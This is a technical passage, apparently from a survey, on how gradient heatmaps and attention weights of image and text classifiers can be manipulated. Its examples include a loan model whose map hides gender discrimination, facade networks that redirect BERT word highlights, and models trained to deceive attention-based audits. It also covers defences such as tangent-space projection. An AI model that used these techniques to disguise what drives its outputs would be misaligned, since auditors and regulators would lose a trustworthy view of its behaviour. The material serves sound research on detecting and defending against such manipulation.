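Heo and colleagues manipulated the heatmaps of three particular networks with a small loss of accuracy. In *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent*, Anders, Pasliev and colleagues (2020) prove that for any classifier with bounded gradients, another classifier exists that gives exactly the same output on all real data but has a gradient map close to one chosen in advance.

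The proof relies on the fact that real data fill only a small part of the input space. An image of 28 by 28 pixels has 784 brightness values, so it is a point in a space of 784 dimensions. A handwritten digit can change in only a few ways, such as slanting, shifting or growing thicker, and still look like a handwritten digit. The directions of these changes form the tangent space at that image, and directions at right angles to it lead off the data manifold. Training uses only real images, so it determines how the output varies along the manifold but not in the other directions, which make up most of the 784 dimensions that the gradient covers.

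Bordt, Upadhyay and colleagues (2022), in *The Manifold Hypothesis for Gradient-Based Explanations*, measured how much of the gradient lies along the data manifold in networks that nobody had manipulated. They generated 1,024-pixel images of digits by feeding 10 numbers at a time into an autoencoder's decoder, the part that rebuilds an image from its compressed form, so they knew the manifold exactly. They then divided the length of the gradient's tangent part by the length of the whole gradient. This ratio would be about $\sqrt{10/1024}\approx0.1$ for a random direction, and it averaged 0.31 for an ordinary network. Roughly nine tenths of the gradient's squared length therefore lay in directions that lead away from the data, because the squared lengths of the two parts add up to that of the whole.

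### A loan model with a redundant feature

Anders and colleagues illustrate the argument with a bank that uses logistic regression to decide on loans. The model adds up the weighted features to get a score $z$, then converts it to a probability, $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$. Gender is 1 for men and −1 for women, and income runs from 0 to 1. The weights are 0.9 for gender and 0.1 for income. With no constant term and a cut-off at a probability of 0.5, every man gets a loan and no woman does. The gradient of the score equals the weights, $(0.9,\ 0.1)$, so the gradient map shows the discrimination.

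The bank now adds each applicant's tax as a third feature. If everyone pays 40% of their income, the expression $0.4\cdot\text{income}-\text{tax}$ is zero for every applicant. The bank can add 1,000 times this expression to the score without changing any decision:

$$0.9\,\text{gender}+0.1\,\text{income}+1000\,(0.4\,\text{income}-\text{tax})=0.9\,\text{gender}+400.1\,\text{income}-1000\,\text{tax}$$

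A woman with an income of 0.5 pays 0.2 in tax. The two models treat her as follows:

| | Original model | Manipulated model |
|---|---|---|
| Weights for gender, income, tax | 0.9, 0.1, 0 | 0.9, 400.1, −1000 |
| Her score | −0.9 + 0.05 + 0 = −0.85 | −0.9 + 200.05 − 200 = −0.85 |
| Her probability of a loan | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Gender's share of the gradient map | 90% | 0.06% |
| Gender's share of gradient times input | 95% | 0.2% |

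A man with the same income and tax has a probability of 0.72 under both models. Gender still decides who gets a loan, but the manipulated model's map seems to show that only income and tax matter.

Some of the earlier safeguards fail here. Explaining the probability instead of the score removes a function added to every logit, but in the loan model it multiplies all three entries of the gradient by the same number, so their shares don't change. A deletion test also supports the misleading map. Setting the woman's income to zero while leaving her tax at 0.2 lowers the manipulated score from −0.85 to −200.9, while setting gender to zero raises it only to 0.05. But the first change describes an impossible applicant, who pays tax on no income. Comparing a man and a woman with the same finances gives the right answer because both are possible applicants.

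The map is still correct about the manipulated function. If tax rose by 0.001 and income stayed the same, the score would fall by 1. The map misleads because no applicant's tax changes while their income stays the same.

### The theorem and its proof

The theorem extends this trick from a flat plane to curved data. It assumes that the data lie on a smooth surface $S$ with $d$ dimensions inside a space with $D$ dimensions, where $d$ is much smaller than $D$. Let $g$ be the original classifier's output for one class, and let $h^t(x)$ be the target map, which may differ from image to image. Anders and colleagues rescale the maps so that every entry lies between −0.5 and 0.5. Another classifier $\tilde g$ then exists such that, for every $x$ in $S$,

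$$\tilde g(x)=g(x)\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac1D\sum_{i=1}^{D}\big(\nabla_i\tilde g(x)-h^t_i(x)\big)^2\le\frac dD.$$

The proof begins with a small patch of the surface. Near any point of $S$, one can choose coordinates that make the patch flat. The coordinates $y_1,\dots,y_d$ run along the surface, and $z_{d+1},\dots,z_D$ measure the distance from it in the remaining directions, so they are all zero on $S$. On this patch, the new classifier is

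$$\tilde g(y,z)=g(y)+\sum_{i=d+1}^{D}z_i\,h^t_i(y).$$

On the surface, every $z_i$ is zero, so the sum is zero and the output equals the original output. The slope in the direction of $z_i$ is $h_i^t$, which matches the target. In the loan model, $0.4\cdot\text{income}-\text{tax}$ corresponds to $z$, and its slope is 1,000.

A curved surface usually needs many patches, so the proof blends the local functions with smooth weights that add up to 1 everywhere. All the local functions equal $g$ on the surface, so their weighted average does too. The slopes of the weights cancel because the sum of the weights is constant, so the blended function keeps the chosen slopes.

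In the new gradient, $D-d$ of the $D$ entries match the target exactly, and the other $d$ are still those of the original classifier. Each of these $d$ entries differs from the target by at most 1, so the squared errors add up to at most $d$, and dividing by $D$ gives the bound.

Anders and colleagues also prove the result for gradient times input and for the ε-rule of LRP. Gradient times input needs an extra condition because its map is always zero wherever the input is zero, so they shift the data to make the relevant values nonzero. The LRP proof uses the fact that the ε-rule equals gradient times input in ReLU networks, although the function constructed in the proof need not be one. The theorem does not cover Integrated Gradients, which also uses gradients at points between the baseline and the image.

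The theorem proves that a suitable function exists, but not that a network of a given size can compute it or that training would find it.

### What the error bound guarantees

If the target map is mostly blank, a heatmap can have a small mean squared error without showing any of the target. Suppose the target has $k$ bright pixels with a score of 0.5 and is zero elsewhere. Its squared scores add up to $k/4$, so a blank map has a mean squared error of $k/(4D)$. This is within the bound of $d/D$ whenever $k\le4d$.

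The number of pixels this allows depends on the dimension of the data. Pope, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning*, estimated 7 to 13 dimensions for MNIST and 26 to 43 for ImageNet, whose images have 150,528 colour values. With 13 dimensions, a blank map satisfies the bound for any MNIST target of up to 52 bright pixels. For a target with 150 bright pixels, the bound allows a total squared error of 13, about 35% of the target's total of 37.5. The guarantee is much stronger for ImageNet, where the permitted error is about 1% of the target's total if a tenth of the colour values are bright.

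The bound also depends on the proof applying the limit of 0.5 to the coordinates along and away from the surface, which are generally not the pixels. Suppose a dataset contains only uniformly grey images with 784 pixels. These images form a line, so $d=1$. If the score is half the sum of the pixels, every pixel has a gradient of 0.5. Any classifier with the same output on all grey images must also have an average gradient of 0.5, because brightening all the pixels together has to raise the score by the same amount. No such classifier can match a target of −0.5 at every pixel, and the mean squared error is at least 1, far more than $1/784$. This does not contradict the theorem, because the slope along the line is $0.5\sqrt{784}=14$, which exceeds the limit. Rescaling the slope to 0.5 would shrink the heatmap values so much that the bound would barely constrain them.

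The construction in the proof shows what a manipulator can achieve better than the bound does. The new map adds the tangent part of the original gradient to the part of the target at right angles to the data. The manipulator can multiply the second part by a large number, as the bank did with 1,000, so that the original gradient becomes too small to see when the software rescales the map. The manipulation works even on the loan model, where the data has three features and two dimensions and the bound of $2/3$ guarantees almost nothing.

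After this scaling, the map lacks only the target's tangent part, which for a random target holds only about $d/D$ of its squared length. Even a single bright pixel can be easy to produce. If a corner pixel is black in every real image, the manipulator can add a large multiple of that pixel's difference from black to the score. This leaves the outputs on real images unchanged and makes the corner bright in the map. The hardest targets to produce are those that resemble the ways real images vary.

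### A "42" on clothes and photographs

Anders and colleagues tested the idea on three image datasets. They used a four-layer convolutional network for MNIST and FashionMNIST and VGG16 for CIFAR10. The target was the number 42, drawn as a heatmap, whatever the image showed. They fine-tuned each network with the loss

$$\mathcal L=\sum_i\lVert g(x_i)-\tilde g(x_i)\rVert^2+\gamma\sum_i\lVert h_{\tilde g}(x_i)-h^t\rVert^2,$$

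where $h_{\tilde g}$ is the manipulated network's map and $\gamma=4$. Heo and colleagues had rewarded correct labels, but the first term here keeps the outputs close to those of the original network, so it also preserves its mistakes and its degree of confidence.

The manipulated maps had a structural similarity of about 0.8 to the target, and the 42 also appeared for test images not used in the fine-tuning. The 42 appeared in the gradient, gradient times input and Integrated Gradients maps of a single manipulated network, so comparing these methods with one another would not have exposed the manipulation.

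The paper puts the change in accuracy at about 0.2%, but its detailed results show a larger loss on CIFAR10:

| Method manipulated | MNIST | FashionMNIST | CIFAR10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original network) | 98.97% | 94.72% | 92.47% |
| Gradient | 98.84% | 94.58% | 91.77% |
| Gradient times input | 98.96% | 94.48% | 91.53% |
| Integrated Gradients | 98.95% | 94.65% | 91.62% |
| LRP | 98.95% | 94.68% | 92.08% |

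The loss was at most 0.24 percentage points on the two greyscale datasets and between 0.39 and 0.94 points on CIFAR10. The mean squared difference between the original and manipulated probabilities was at most 0.0013 on the greyscale datasets and 0.006 to 0.009 on CIFAR10. Fine-tuning therefore came close to the theorem's exact equality on the simple greyscale images, but less so on CIFAR10's photographs.

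### How well real images fit the assumption

The theorem requires data with few dimensions, and estimates of the number of dimensions vary. Pope and colleagues estimated it from the distances between neighbouring images. In $d$ dimensions, doubling the distance from a point multiplies the number of neighbours within that distance by about $2^d$, so the distances to the nearest neighbours indicate $d$. They checked the method on artificial dog pictures from a generator in which only 10 input numbers varied, and the estimates settled around 10.

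Other estimators give different values, sometimes very different ones. *A Survey and Comparative Evaluation of Intrinsic Dimension Estimators* (2025) applied eight of them to MNIST images of the digit 1. Seven gave between 7.9 and 15.4 dimensions, and one gave 84.7. The outlier is probably too high, since the same estimator gave 25.7 for pictures of a sculpted face that varied only in lighting and two camera angles. By contrast, Schulte and Rügamer (2026), in *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations*, show that two common estimators, including the one Pope and colleagues used, underestimate the dimension, and that the error grows rapidly as the true dimension increases.

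For ImageNet, the argument would hold even if the estimated dimension were far too low. If the true dimension were 100 times the estimate of 43, the data would still fill less than 3% of the available dimensions. The margin is smaller for MNIST, where 85 dimensions would be 11% of the 784.

Images may also lie on several surfaces instead of one. In *Verifying the Union of Manifolds Hypothesis for Image Data*, Brown, Caterini and colleagues (2022) argue that a 2 can turn smoothly into any other 2, but that a 2 changing into an 8 would pass through images that are neither. They trained a separate image generator for each class and compared them with a single generator given the same total amount of computation. On MNIST, the separate generators produced more realistic images, with an error score of 13.5 compared with 19.1 for the single generator. The estimated dimension also differed between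 classes. In *Learning normalized image densities via dual score matching*, Guth, Kadkhodaie and Simoncelli (2025) likewise found that the local dimension varies considerably with an image's content.

The proof still holds for separate surfaces, because its patches can cover each one independently. Places where surfaces meet are harder to handle. *Computing Diffusion Geometry* (2026) gives the example of three lines joined in a Y, which is one-dimensional everywhere but is not a manifold at the junction. At that point, a function's values along the three lines fix its slope in more than one direction, which leaves the manipulator less freedom to choose the heatmap.

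A more general difficulty is that real images lie near a surface and not exactly on it, as *Polynomial Denoisers on the Image Manifold* (2026) notes. In the loan example, a similar deviation would occur if the man with an income of 0.5 paid 0.201 in tax instead of 0.2, perhaps because of rounding. His score from the original classifier would remain 0.95, but his score from the manipulated one would fall by 1 to −0.05, and he would lose the loan.

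The bank could reduce this risk by adding 10 times the redundant expression instead of 1,000 times. The weights would be $(0.9,\ 4.1,\ -10)$, and the rounding error would lower the score by only 0.01. Gender's share of the map would then be 6%, which is still misleading but easier to notice. The further the data stray from the surface, the more the predictions change when the map is altered substantially. This may partly explain why the CIFAR10 networks lost more accuracy, although Anders and colleagues did not test it.

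### Projecting the map onto the data

If the misleading part of the map lies at right angles to the data, one can remove it. Anders and colleagues replace the gradient with its tangent part,

$$\hat h(x)=P\,\nabla g(x),$$

where $P$ projects onto the tangent space at $x$. Two classifiers with the same outputs everywhere on the surface must also have the same slopes along it, so their projected gradients are equal. A manipulator cannot change the projected map without changing the outputs on real data.

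In the loan example, the direction at right angles to the data is $u=(0,\ 0.4,\ -1)$. Projection subtracts whatever part of the weights $w$ points that way:

$$Pw=w-\frac{w\cdot u}{u\cdot u}\,u$$

For the original weights, $w\cdot u=0.04$ and $u\cdot u=1.16$, so the projected weights are about $(0.9,\ 0.086,\ 0.034)$. The manipulated weights equal the original ones plus $1000u$. The projection removes this added term, so both models get the same map, in which gender again dominates.

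Tax now has an attribution of 0.034, even though the original model ignores it. Projection divides the credit for income between income and tax because the two always change together. The projected map therefore describes how the model's score varies among real applicants and no longer shows which features the model uses.

For images, $P$ has to be estimated. On MNIST and FashionMNIST, Anders and colleagues fitted a flat 30-dimensional surface to each image and its nearest neighbours in the training set. This did not work on CIFAR10, because a photograph's nearest neighbours were often pictures of different things. Instead, they trained an autoencoder for each class, calculated how the decoder's output changed with each of its input numbers, and used the strongest of these changes as the tangent directions. The procedure took about 48 hours on four Tesla P100 graphics processors. They left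 ImageNet to future work.

The projected maps of the original and manipulated networks looked alike, which is evidence that the fine-tuning had mostly changed the networks' response to unrealistic images rather than their use of real ones. Heo and colleagues' deletion test had left this question partly open. Anders and colleagues also attacked the projected maps directly by fine-tuning networks to show the 42 after projection. These maps changed much less than unprojected ones, even with $\gamma$ raised from 4 to 9. They still changed somewhat, as expected, since the tangent space is an estimate and the outputs are only approximately equal.

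The repair requires representative data. A regulator who has the network but not the training images could not find an image's neighbours or train a suitable autoencoder. A related defence in *Towards Robust Explanations for Deep Neural Networks* (Dombrowski, Anders and colleagues, 2020) would not help this regulator, because it reduces a network's curvature to protect against altered inputs, not altered models.

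Projection can also make a poor map look convincing. Bordt and colleagues note that even a random direction within the tangent space produces a structured picture, because it is built from the ways real images vary. Such a picture has no connection to any network and would fail the randomization test. They conclude that lying in the tangent space is necessary but not sufficient for a good explanation. When participants in their user study judged which of two maps for the same digit was more structured, they chose the one with the larger tangent part 315 times and the other 143 times. This result supports the plausibility of maps with a larger tangent part, but not their fidelity.

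The loan example works partly because Anders and colleagues treat gender as continuous. In their data it takes only the values 1 and −1, so the applicants lie on two separate lines, one for men and one for women. Along each line, only income and tax change, and they change together. Projecting the openly discriminatory model's map onto that direction gives $(0,\ 0.086,\ 0.034)$, which removes gender from the map. A manipulator could also hide gender without adding tax as a feature. The term $-0.45\,(\text{gender}^3-\text{gender})$ is zero for every applicant, but its slope at both values of gender is −0.9, which cancels the gradient for gender.

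The same problem could affect images if Brown and colleagues are right that different classes lie on separate surfaces, because no tangent direction would lead from a 2 to an 8. The projected map would show what changes a network's confidence from one 2 to another, but it could miss the features that separate 2s from 8s. The CIFAR10 autoencoders impose this restriction, since each one learned only how images of a single class vary.

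Robust training can also bring the gradient closer to the data. In Bordt and colleagues' experiments, it raised the tangent share on the generated digits from 0.31 to 0.68. This helps developers who want more informative maps, but it doesn't prevent a developer who controls the training from producing misleading ones.

### Integration paths that follow the data

Later work has focused on Integrated Gradients, whose straight line from a black image to a photograph passes through images unlike real photographs. *Manifold Integrated Gradients* (2024) replaces the line with a shortest path along a learned manifold. Simpson, Costanza and colleagues (2025), in *Tangentially Aligned Integrated Gradients for User-Friendly Explanations*, keep the straight line but search for a baseline that brings the resulting map into the manifold's tangent space. In their three example images, 92% to 95% of the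 map's squared length lay in that space, compared with 5% to 24% for four common baselines. They used only datasets of small images, such as MNIST and CIFAR10.

Kim, Lim and colleagues (2026) brought the approach to ImageNet in *Manifold-Aligned Guided Integrated Gradients for Reliable Feature Attribution*. They used existing autoencoders from image generators instead of training new ones. Their path runs through the autoencoder's compressed representation, and the decoder turns each point on the path into a plausible image. They scored each map by taking the network's average confidence as they added pixels in order of importance, then subtracting its average confidence as they removed pixels in the same order.

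| Method | ResNet18 | VGG16 | InceptionV1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.136 | 0.247 | 0.202 |
| Best earlier path method | 0.254 | 0.304 | 0.277 |
| Path through the autoencoder | 0.271 | 0.326 | 0.328 |

The result depends on the autoencoder in a way that is hard to check. Kim and colleagues compared four autoencoders on ResNet18, and the one that reconstructed images most accurately produced the lowest-scoring maps. Good reconstruction therefore does not guarantee a good estimate of the tangent space, although Anders and colleagues used reconstruction quality to choose the number of tangent directions.

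Kim and colleagues tested ordinary classifiers, and a path that follows the data does not by itself protect against a manipulated one. In the loan example, every point on the straight line from a baseline of zero to the woman with an income of 0.5 satisfies the rule that tax is 0.4 times income. Integrated Gradients still gives $(-0.9,\ 200.05,\ -200)$ for the manipulated model. The scores must still add up to −0.85, as they do for the original model, but the manipulator controls how that total is divided between income and tax. Removing the false scores requires projecting the gradients as well as choosing a realistic path.

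## Text classifiers whose word highlights and attention can be redirected

Text leaves even more room for this kind of manipulation than images do. A language model represents each word as an embedding, a list of numbers, drawn from a fixed set. The gradient measures how the output would change if an embedding shifted slightly, but a slightly shifted embedding of "film" doesn't correspond to any word. Two classifiers can therefore give the same output for every possible sentence and still have different gradients.

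Wang, Tuyls and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient-based Analysis of NLP Models is Manipulable*, redirected the word highlights of classifiers based on BERT, a transformer that researchers fine-tune for many language tasks. They added a second network because fine-tuning the classifier itself to show misleading highlights, as Heo and colleagues had done with images, noticeably reduced accuracy in preliminary experiments.

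### Predictions from one network, highlights from another

The second network, $g$, which they call a facade, is small and takes the same input as the original classifier. The merged model adds up the two networks' outputs:

$$\tilde f(x)=f_{\text{orig}}(x)+g(x)$$

To draw a map, they score word $i$, with embedding $x_i$, by

$$a_i=\frac{|\nabla_{x_i}\mathcal L\cdot x_i|}{\sum_j|\nabla_{x_j}\mathcal L\cdot x_j|},$$

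where $\mathcal L$ is the loss for the class the model predicts. This is the absolute value of gradient times input, scaled so that the scores in a sentence add up to 1. They trained the facade to minimise

$$-\lambda\sum_{i\in A}a_i-H\big(g(x)\big),$$

with $\lambda=1000$. The first term rewards high scores for a chosen set of words, $A$. The second rewards high entropy $H$, which is greatest when the facade gives every class the same probability. The facade then hardly affects the prediction, but its steep gradients dominate the map. The construction resembles adding one function to every logit, except that an exact shift would cancel in a map of the loss, so the facade's logits must have different slopes even where their values are nearly equal.

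A small example shows how a network can be neutral and steep at once. Suppose every word is a single number, either 1 or 2, and a classifier of two-word sentences computes the difference between its positive and negative logits as $4x_2-6$. It uses only the second word. The facade adds

$$50\,x_1(x_1-1)(x_1-2),$$

which is zero for both possible first words. For the sentence $(1,\ 2)$, the output is 2 with or without the facade, but the gradient changes from $(0,\ 4)$ to $(-50,\ 4)$. The first word's share of the map rises from 0 to 86%, although changing that word never changes the output.

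Wang and colleagues tested four tasks: judging the sentiment of film reviews, deciding whether one sentence follows from another (natural language inference), answering questions about a passage, and distinguishing physicians from surgeons by their biographies. One type of facade highlighted the first word of the text. The table gives the percentage of texts in which that word ranked highest, before and after the merger.

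| Task | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 8.3 → 99.5 | 7.9 → 98.3 | 2.2 → 2.8 |
| Inference | 0.6 → 98.3 | 1.1 → 97.1 | 0.3 → 2.5 |
| Question answering | 0.5 → 49.0 | 0.4 → 62.7 | 5.6 → 5.6 |
| Biographies | 5.8 → 97.4 | 6.4 → 87.9 | 1.0 → 2.9 |

Accuracy on sentiment was 92.7% before the merger and 92.8% after it, and the original and merged models gave the same prediction 99% of the time. On inference, accuracy went from 90.7% to 90.5%, with 98% of predictions unchanged. The facade alone did no better than guessing on either task.

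The merged model contains the original network with its weights unchanged, and that network still determines nearly all the predictions. The model's reasoning is therefore unlikely to have changed along with the heatmap, as it might have in Heo and colleagues' fine-tuned networks. A test with HotFlip, which replaces the word with the steepest gradient until the prediction changes, supports this conclusion. In the original model, 31.7% of sentiment examples needed only one replacement. In the merged model, a similar share needed two, because HotFlip usually wasted the first replacement on the first word.

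Another type of facade highlighted stop words, common words such as "the" and "of". Wang and colleagues trained one for sentiment and reused it on the biography classifier, which they had deliberately biased by removing most female surgeons and male physicians from its training data. In the gradient maps, stop words ranked highest in 97.2% of the sentiment sentences and 87.9% of the biographies. In the biographies, the average score of a gender pronoun fell from 15% above a typical word's to 56% below it. Two classifiers trained for unrelated tasks thus showed the same pattern of highlights, though their maps were not identical because the original networks still contributed to each.

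### Why Integrated Gradients mostly resisted

Implementation invariance cannot fully explain why Integrated Gradients resists manipulation. Wang and colleagues attribute the resistance to it because the original and merged models make almost the same predictions, but the two models may disagree on embeddings that match no word. Anders and colleagues had also manipulated Integrated Gradients maps while barely changing the outputs on real images.

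Completeness gives a more specific explanation. Integrated Gradients scores for a sum of two functions are the sums of their separate scores, so the facade's scores can be considered on their own. By completeness, they must add up to the difference between the facade's output for the sentence and its output for the baseline, which here consists of embeddings set to zero. If the facade is nearly neutral at both points, its steep slopes have to cancel out along the path between them. In the two-word example, the facade is zero at 0, 1 and 2, so Integrated Gradients gives the first word a score of 0 and the second word a score of 8, with or without the facade.

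The facade's remaining scores matter more when the original network's gradients are small. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned the sentiment classifier to reduce its gradients before merging it with the facade. Integrated Gradients then ranked the first word highest in 47.8% of sentences, and accuracy was still 92.4%. On the inference task, the same step raised the figure to only 5.6%. Fine-tuning also changed the original network, so the argument that the network's reasoning stayed the same is weaker here.

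They recommend comparing explanation methods that are as different as possible. The facade would not affect methods such as LIME and SHAP, which alter the input and observe the output without using gradients, but other researchers have found separate ways to fool them.

A gradient map can also favour the first word when nobody has tampered with the model. Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025), in *Explanation Bias is a Product*, trained BERT and a newer version, ModernBERT, on random sequences of 20 words or punctuation marks with random labels, so no position should have stood out. In five of six combinations of model and dataset, the plain gradient differed most from the other five methods in how its top-ranked positions were distributed. For ModernBERT and sequences of commas and full stops, the gradient strongly favoured the first position. Kamp and colleagues attribute the difference to the method,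 because the other methods explained the same networks. But a network trained on random labels may still respond more to some positions than to others, so the plain gradient could be partly right.

### Different attention with the same prediction

Many heatmaps over text show attention weights instead of gradients. In an attention layer, the model gives each word $t$ a weight $\alpha_t$. The weights are never negative and add up to 1. The model then averages the words' internal vectors $h_t$ and passes on the result:

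$$h_\alpha=\sum_t\alpha_t h_t$$

A large attention weight may not mean that a word was important to the model's output. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, tested this mainly on BiLSTMs, networks that pass information along a text in both directions before they apply attention. In one negative film review, the model gave a high weight to "waste". Jain and Wallace found another set of weights that emphasised "was" and produced the same output, 0.01 on a scale from negative to positive. Shuffling the weights at random typically changed the output by 0.006.

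This is possible because the prediction depends on the weights only through the average. If two words have vectors that shift the output by the same amount in the same direction, weight can move from one word to the other without changing the prediction. In a BiLSTM, each word's vector also carries information from other words, which makes such pairs more likely.

Jain and Wallace then searched for the most different weights that would change a classifier's output by at most 0.01. They measured the difference by the Jensen–Shannon divergence,

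$$\mathrm{JSD}(\alpha,\beta)=\tfrac12\mathrm{KL}\big(\alpha\,\|\,m\big)+\tfrac12\mathrm{KL}\big(\beta\,\|\,m\big),\qquad m=\tfrac{\alpha+\beta}{2},$$

where $\mathrm{KL}(\alpha\,\|\,m)=\sum_t\alpha_t\log(\alpha_t/m_t)$. It is 0 for identical weights and about 0.69 for weights on entirely different words. For many texts, the search came close to the maximum. An exception was hospital notes that the model had classified as showing diabetes. A few words in these notes reveal the diagnosis, and moving attention away from them changed the prediction.

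Jain and Wallace also compared attention with gradients using Kendall's $\tau$, which is the share of word pairs that two maps rank in the same order minus the share they rank in opposite orders. On the classification tasks, the average was between 0.08 and 0.47 for BiLSTMs and between 0.65 and 0.81 for simpler models that process each word separately before averaging. The gap suggests that much of the disagreement comes from the BiLSTM's mixing of words. Jain and Wallace do not treat gradients as the correct answer, and the facade networks justify that caution.

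### Whether a whole model can produce the other map

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, objected that no model had produced Jain and Wallace's alternative attention weights. Jain and Wallace had detached the weights from the part of the network that computes them and searched for alternatives separately for each text. An average film review in their data has 179 words, so the search could adjust 179 weights to match a single output. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that attention may provide one explanation among several, and that finding another does not make it false.

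They first checked whether the models needed attention at all by giving every word the same weight. For news articles, this barely changed the F1 score, which combines precision and recall and is 1 for a perfect classifier. It went from 0.964 to 0.960, so an attention map for this task can explain little. For diabetes, the score fell from 0.775 to 0.706.

They then trained complete models, which they call adversaries, to match the original model's predictions $\hat y$ while using different attention:

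$$\mathcal L=\mathrm{TVD}(\hat y_a,\hat y_b)-\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\alpha_a\,\|\,\alpha_b)$$

The subscripts stand for the adversary and the original (base) model, and TVD is half the sum of the absolute differences between their class probabilities. An adversary has to use one set of parameters for all texts, which is much stricter than finding new weights for each text.

Wiegreffe and Pinter also trained a simple network that processes each word in isolation, to judge whether attention marked useful words. They fixed its attention weights to those of either the original model or the adversary. The table shows F1 scores for adversaries trained with $\lambda=0.001$. SST and IMDb are collections of film reviews.

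| Dataset | Original model | Adversary | Divergence in attention | Simple network, original weights | Simple network, adversary's weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.775 | 0.690 | 0.646 | 0.753 | 0.503 |
| Anemia | 0.938 | 0.938 | 0.576 | 0.931 | 0.932 |
| SST | 0.831 | 0.815 | 0.623 | 0.824 | 0.592 |
| IMDb | 0.902 | 0.905 | 0.615 | 0.905 | 0.700 |

On IMDb, two complete models classified reviews equally well with attention on largely different words. This confirms Jain and Wallace's main concern without relying on their unrealistic search. On the diabetes dataset, making attention this different reduced accuracy. Wiegreffe and Pinter found that, in general, the earlier search had exaggerated how freely attention can vary.

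The simple network did better with the original attention weights than with equal weights on all four datasets. On three of them, it did much worse with the adversary's weights than with the original ones. Ordinary attention therefore tends to mark words that are informative in themselves. This result concerns the words and the task, and does not establish that the original BiLSTM relied on those words. The adversary may have predicted accurately by carrying information from those words to other positions, where the simple network could not use it.

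Two later papers qualified the experiment. According to *Staying True to Your Word* (2020), very different attention may be an alternative explanation rather than a false one, and nobody can tell which without knowing the plausible explanations. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) tried to train similar adversaries for question answering and inference, but could not make their attention differ.

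### Attention trained away from the words a model uses

Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, chose tasks in which they knew which words a model needed, then trained it to give those words little attention. They added a penalty to the usual loss:

$$\mathcal R=-\lambda\log\big(1-\alpha^{\top}m\big)$$

Here $m$ is 1 for each forbidden word and 0 for the others, so $\alpha^{\top}m$ is the total attention on forbidden words.

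The clearest test used Wikipedia biographies labelled as male or female solely by their pronouns. Without the pronouns, a BiLSTM was only 63.3% accurate. With them, it was 100% accurate and placed 96.8% of its attention on them. After training with the attention penalty, it placed less than a millionth of a percent there but was still 100% accurate, which it could not have been without using the pronouns. BERT kept 99.9% accuracy with almost no attention on the pronouns.

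Pruthi and colleagues identified two ways the models got around the penalty. The BiLSTM passed information from the pronouns to neighbouring words before attention was applied. It still classified over 99% of the biographies correctly when the researchers set the pronouns' attention to exactly zero. A simpler model, which cannot pass information between words, classified only about 50% correctly in the same test. It had instead compensated for the pronouns' small attention weights by making their vectors longer. A weight of 0.01 on a vector of length 100 contributes as much to the average as a weight of 0.5 on a vector of length 2.

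The method lowered the BiLSTM's accuracy from 76.9% to about 61% when the forbidden words made up an entire film review and only an irrelevant sentence remained, but BERT's accuracy stayed above 90%.

In a small study, three graduate students looked at attention maps from models that distinguished physicians from surgeons partly by gender. They thought gender had influenced 66% of the predictions when they saw the original attention and none when they saw the manipulated attention, although the models were about equally accurate. They rated the trustworthiness of the manipulated maps 2.67 out of 4, compared with 3.00 for the original maps and 1.00 for maps from Wiegreffe and Pinter's adversary, which usually highlighted a single uninformative word.

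### Attributions for large language models

Most recent tests on large language models use unmanipulated models, but they find similar gaps between attention and behaviour. Dangal and Shakya (2026), in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, increased the attention on articles, prepositions and punctuation by 16% to 24% in several small models. This had no measurable effect on GPT-2 or a LLaMA model with about a billion parameters. But they confirmed the increase only for words five positions back, while they tested its effects over longer distances.

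These models also give the first few tokens (words or word pieces) a great deal of attention whatever those tokens mean, a pattern called an attention sink. In the small LLaMA model, when the position 100 tokens back was at the start of the text, it received 3.7 times as much attention as the position five tokens back. An ordinary attention map can therefore highlight the beginning of a text much as the facade did.

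*Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) examined models instructed not to use a certain word. In cases where the models were likely to use the word, attention to it in the instruction averaged 0.011 when they used it and 0.012 when they did not. Attention to "Do not" averaged 0.006 in both cases. These figures are averaged over attention heads, which each compute their own weights in parallel, so they can hide a head that matters.

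Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, make use of this difference between heads. They removed random parts of the input, measured how the probability of the model's answer changed, and learned a coefficient $\theta_{\ell h}$ for each head $h$ in each layer $\ell$. The score of a passage $s$ is then

$$\sum_{\ell,h}\theta_{\ell h}\,\mathrm{Attn}_{\ell h}(s),$$

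where $\mathrm{Attn}_{\ell h}(s)$ is the attention that the head gives to the passage. The scores were about as reliable as those from methods that repeat the removals for every new text, even for models where averaged attention was quite inaccurate. Attention can therefore be informative once researchers have calibrated it against a model's behaviour. *Contribution Weights* (2026) likewise found that scores that also consider the length and direction of the vectors predict the effect of removing words better than attention alone. This addresses the lengthened vectors that Pruthi and colleagues found, but not information that has moved to another word.

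Gradient-based maps also have weaknesses. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026) combined two masking tests into a single score. Gradient times input scored 29.15 on a question-answering dataset but only 1.69 on IMDb reviews, where the evidence is spread over many words. The other existing methods also did much worse on IMDb.

Huang and Chan (2026) point out that some faithfulness tests keep each word with a probability equal to its score, so a method with higher scores overall keeps more of the text and can look better for that reason alone. In *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, they correct for this by raising the scores to a power chosen to give every method the same average. For example, taking the square root of the scores $(0.81,\ 0.01)$ gives $(0.9,\ 0.1)$, which keeps half the words on average. With this correction, no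 method was consistently best at finding words sufficient for the prediction in Llama and Mistral models.

Comparing several methods, as Wang and colleagues advise, can expose a manipulated map when the methods disagree, but agreement between methods does not show that the map is right, so it is not a substitute for such tests. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (Xie, 2026) studied attributions to features inside a language model rather than to words. The methods' scores correlated with one another at 0.42 to 0.80 but agreed poorly with the features' measured effects.

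## Heatmaps changed by small changes to the input

The manipulations described so far require access to the model. Someone who controls only the input can also change a heatmap, by altering a photograph so slightly that it looks the same and the model still predicts the same class. Dombrowski and colleagues point out that a loan applicant could use such a change to make a lender's decision appear to be based on features the lender is not allowed to use.

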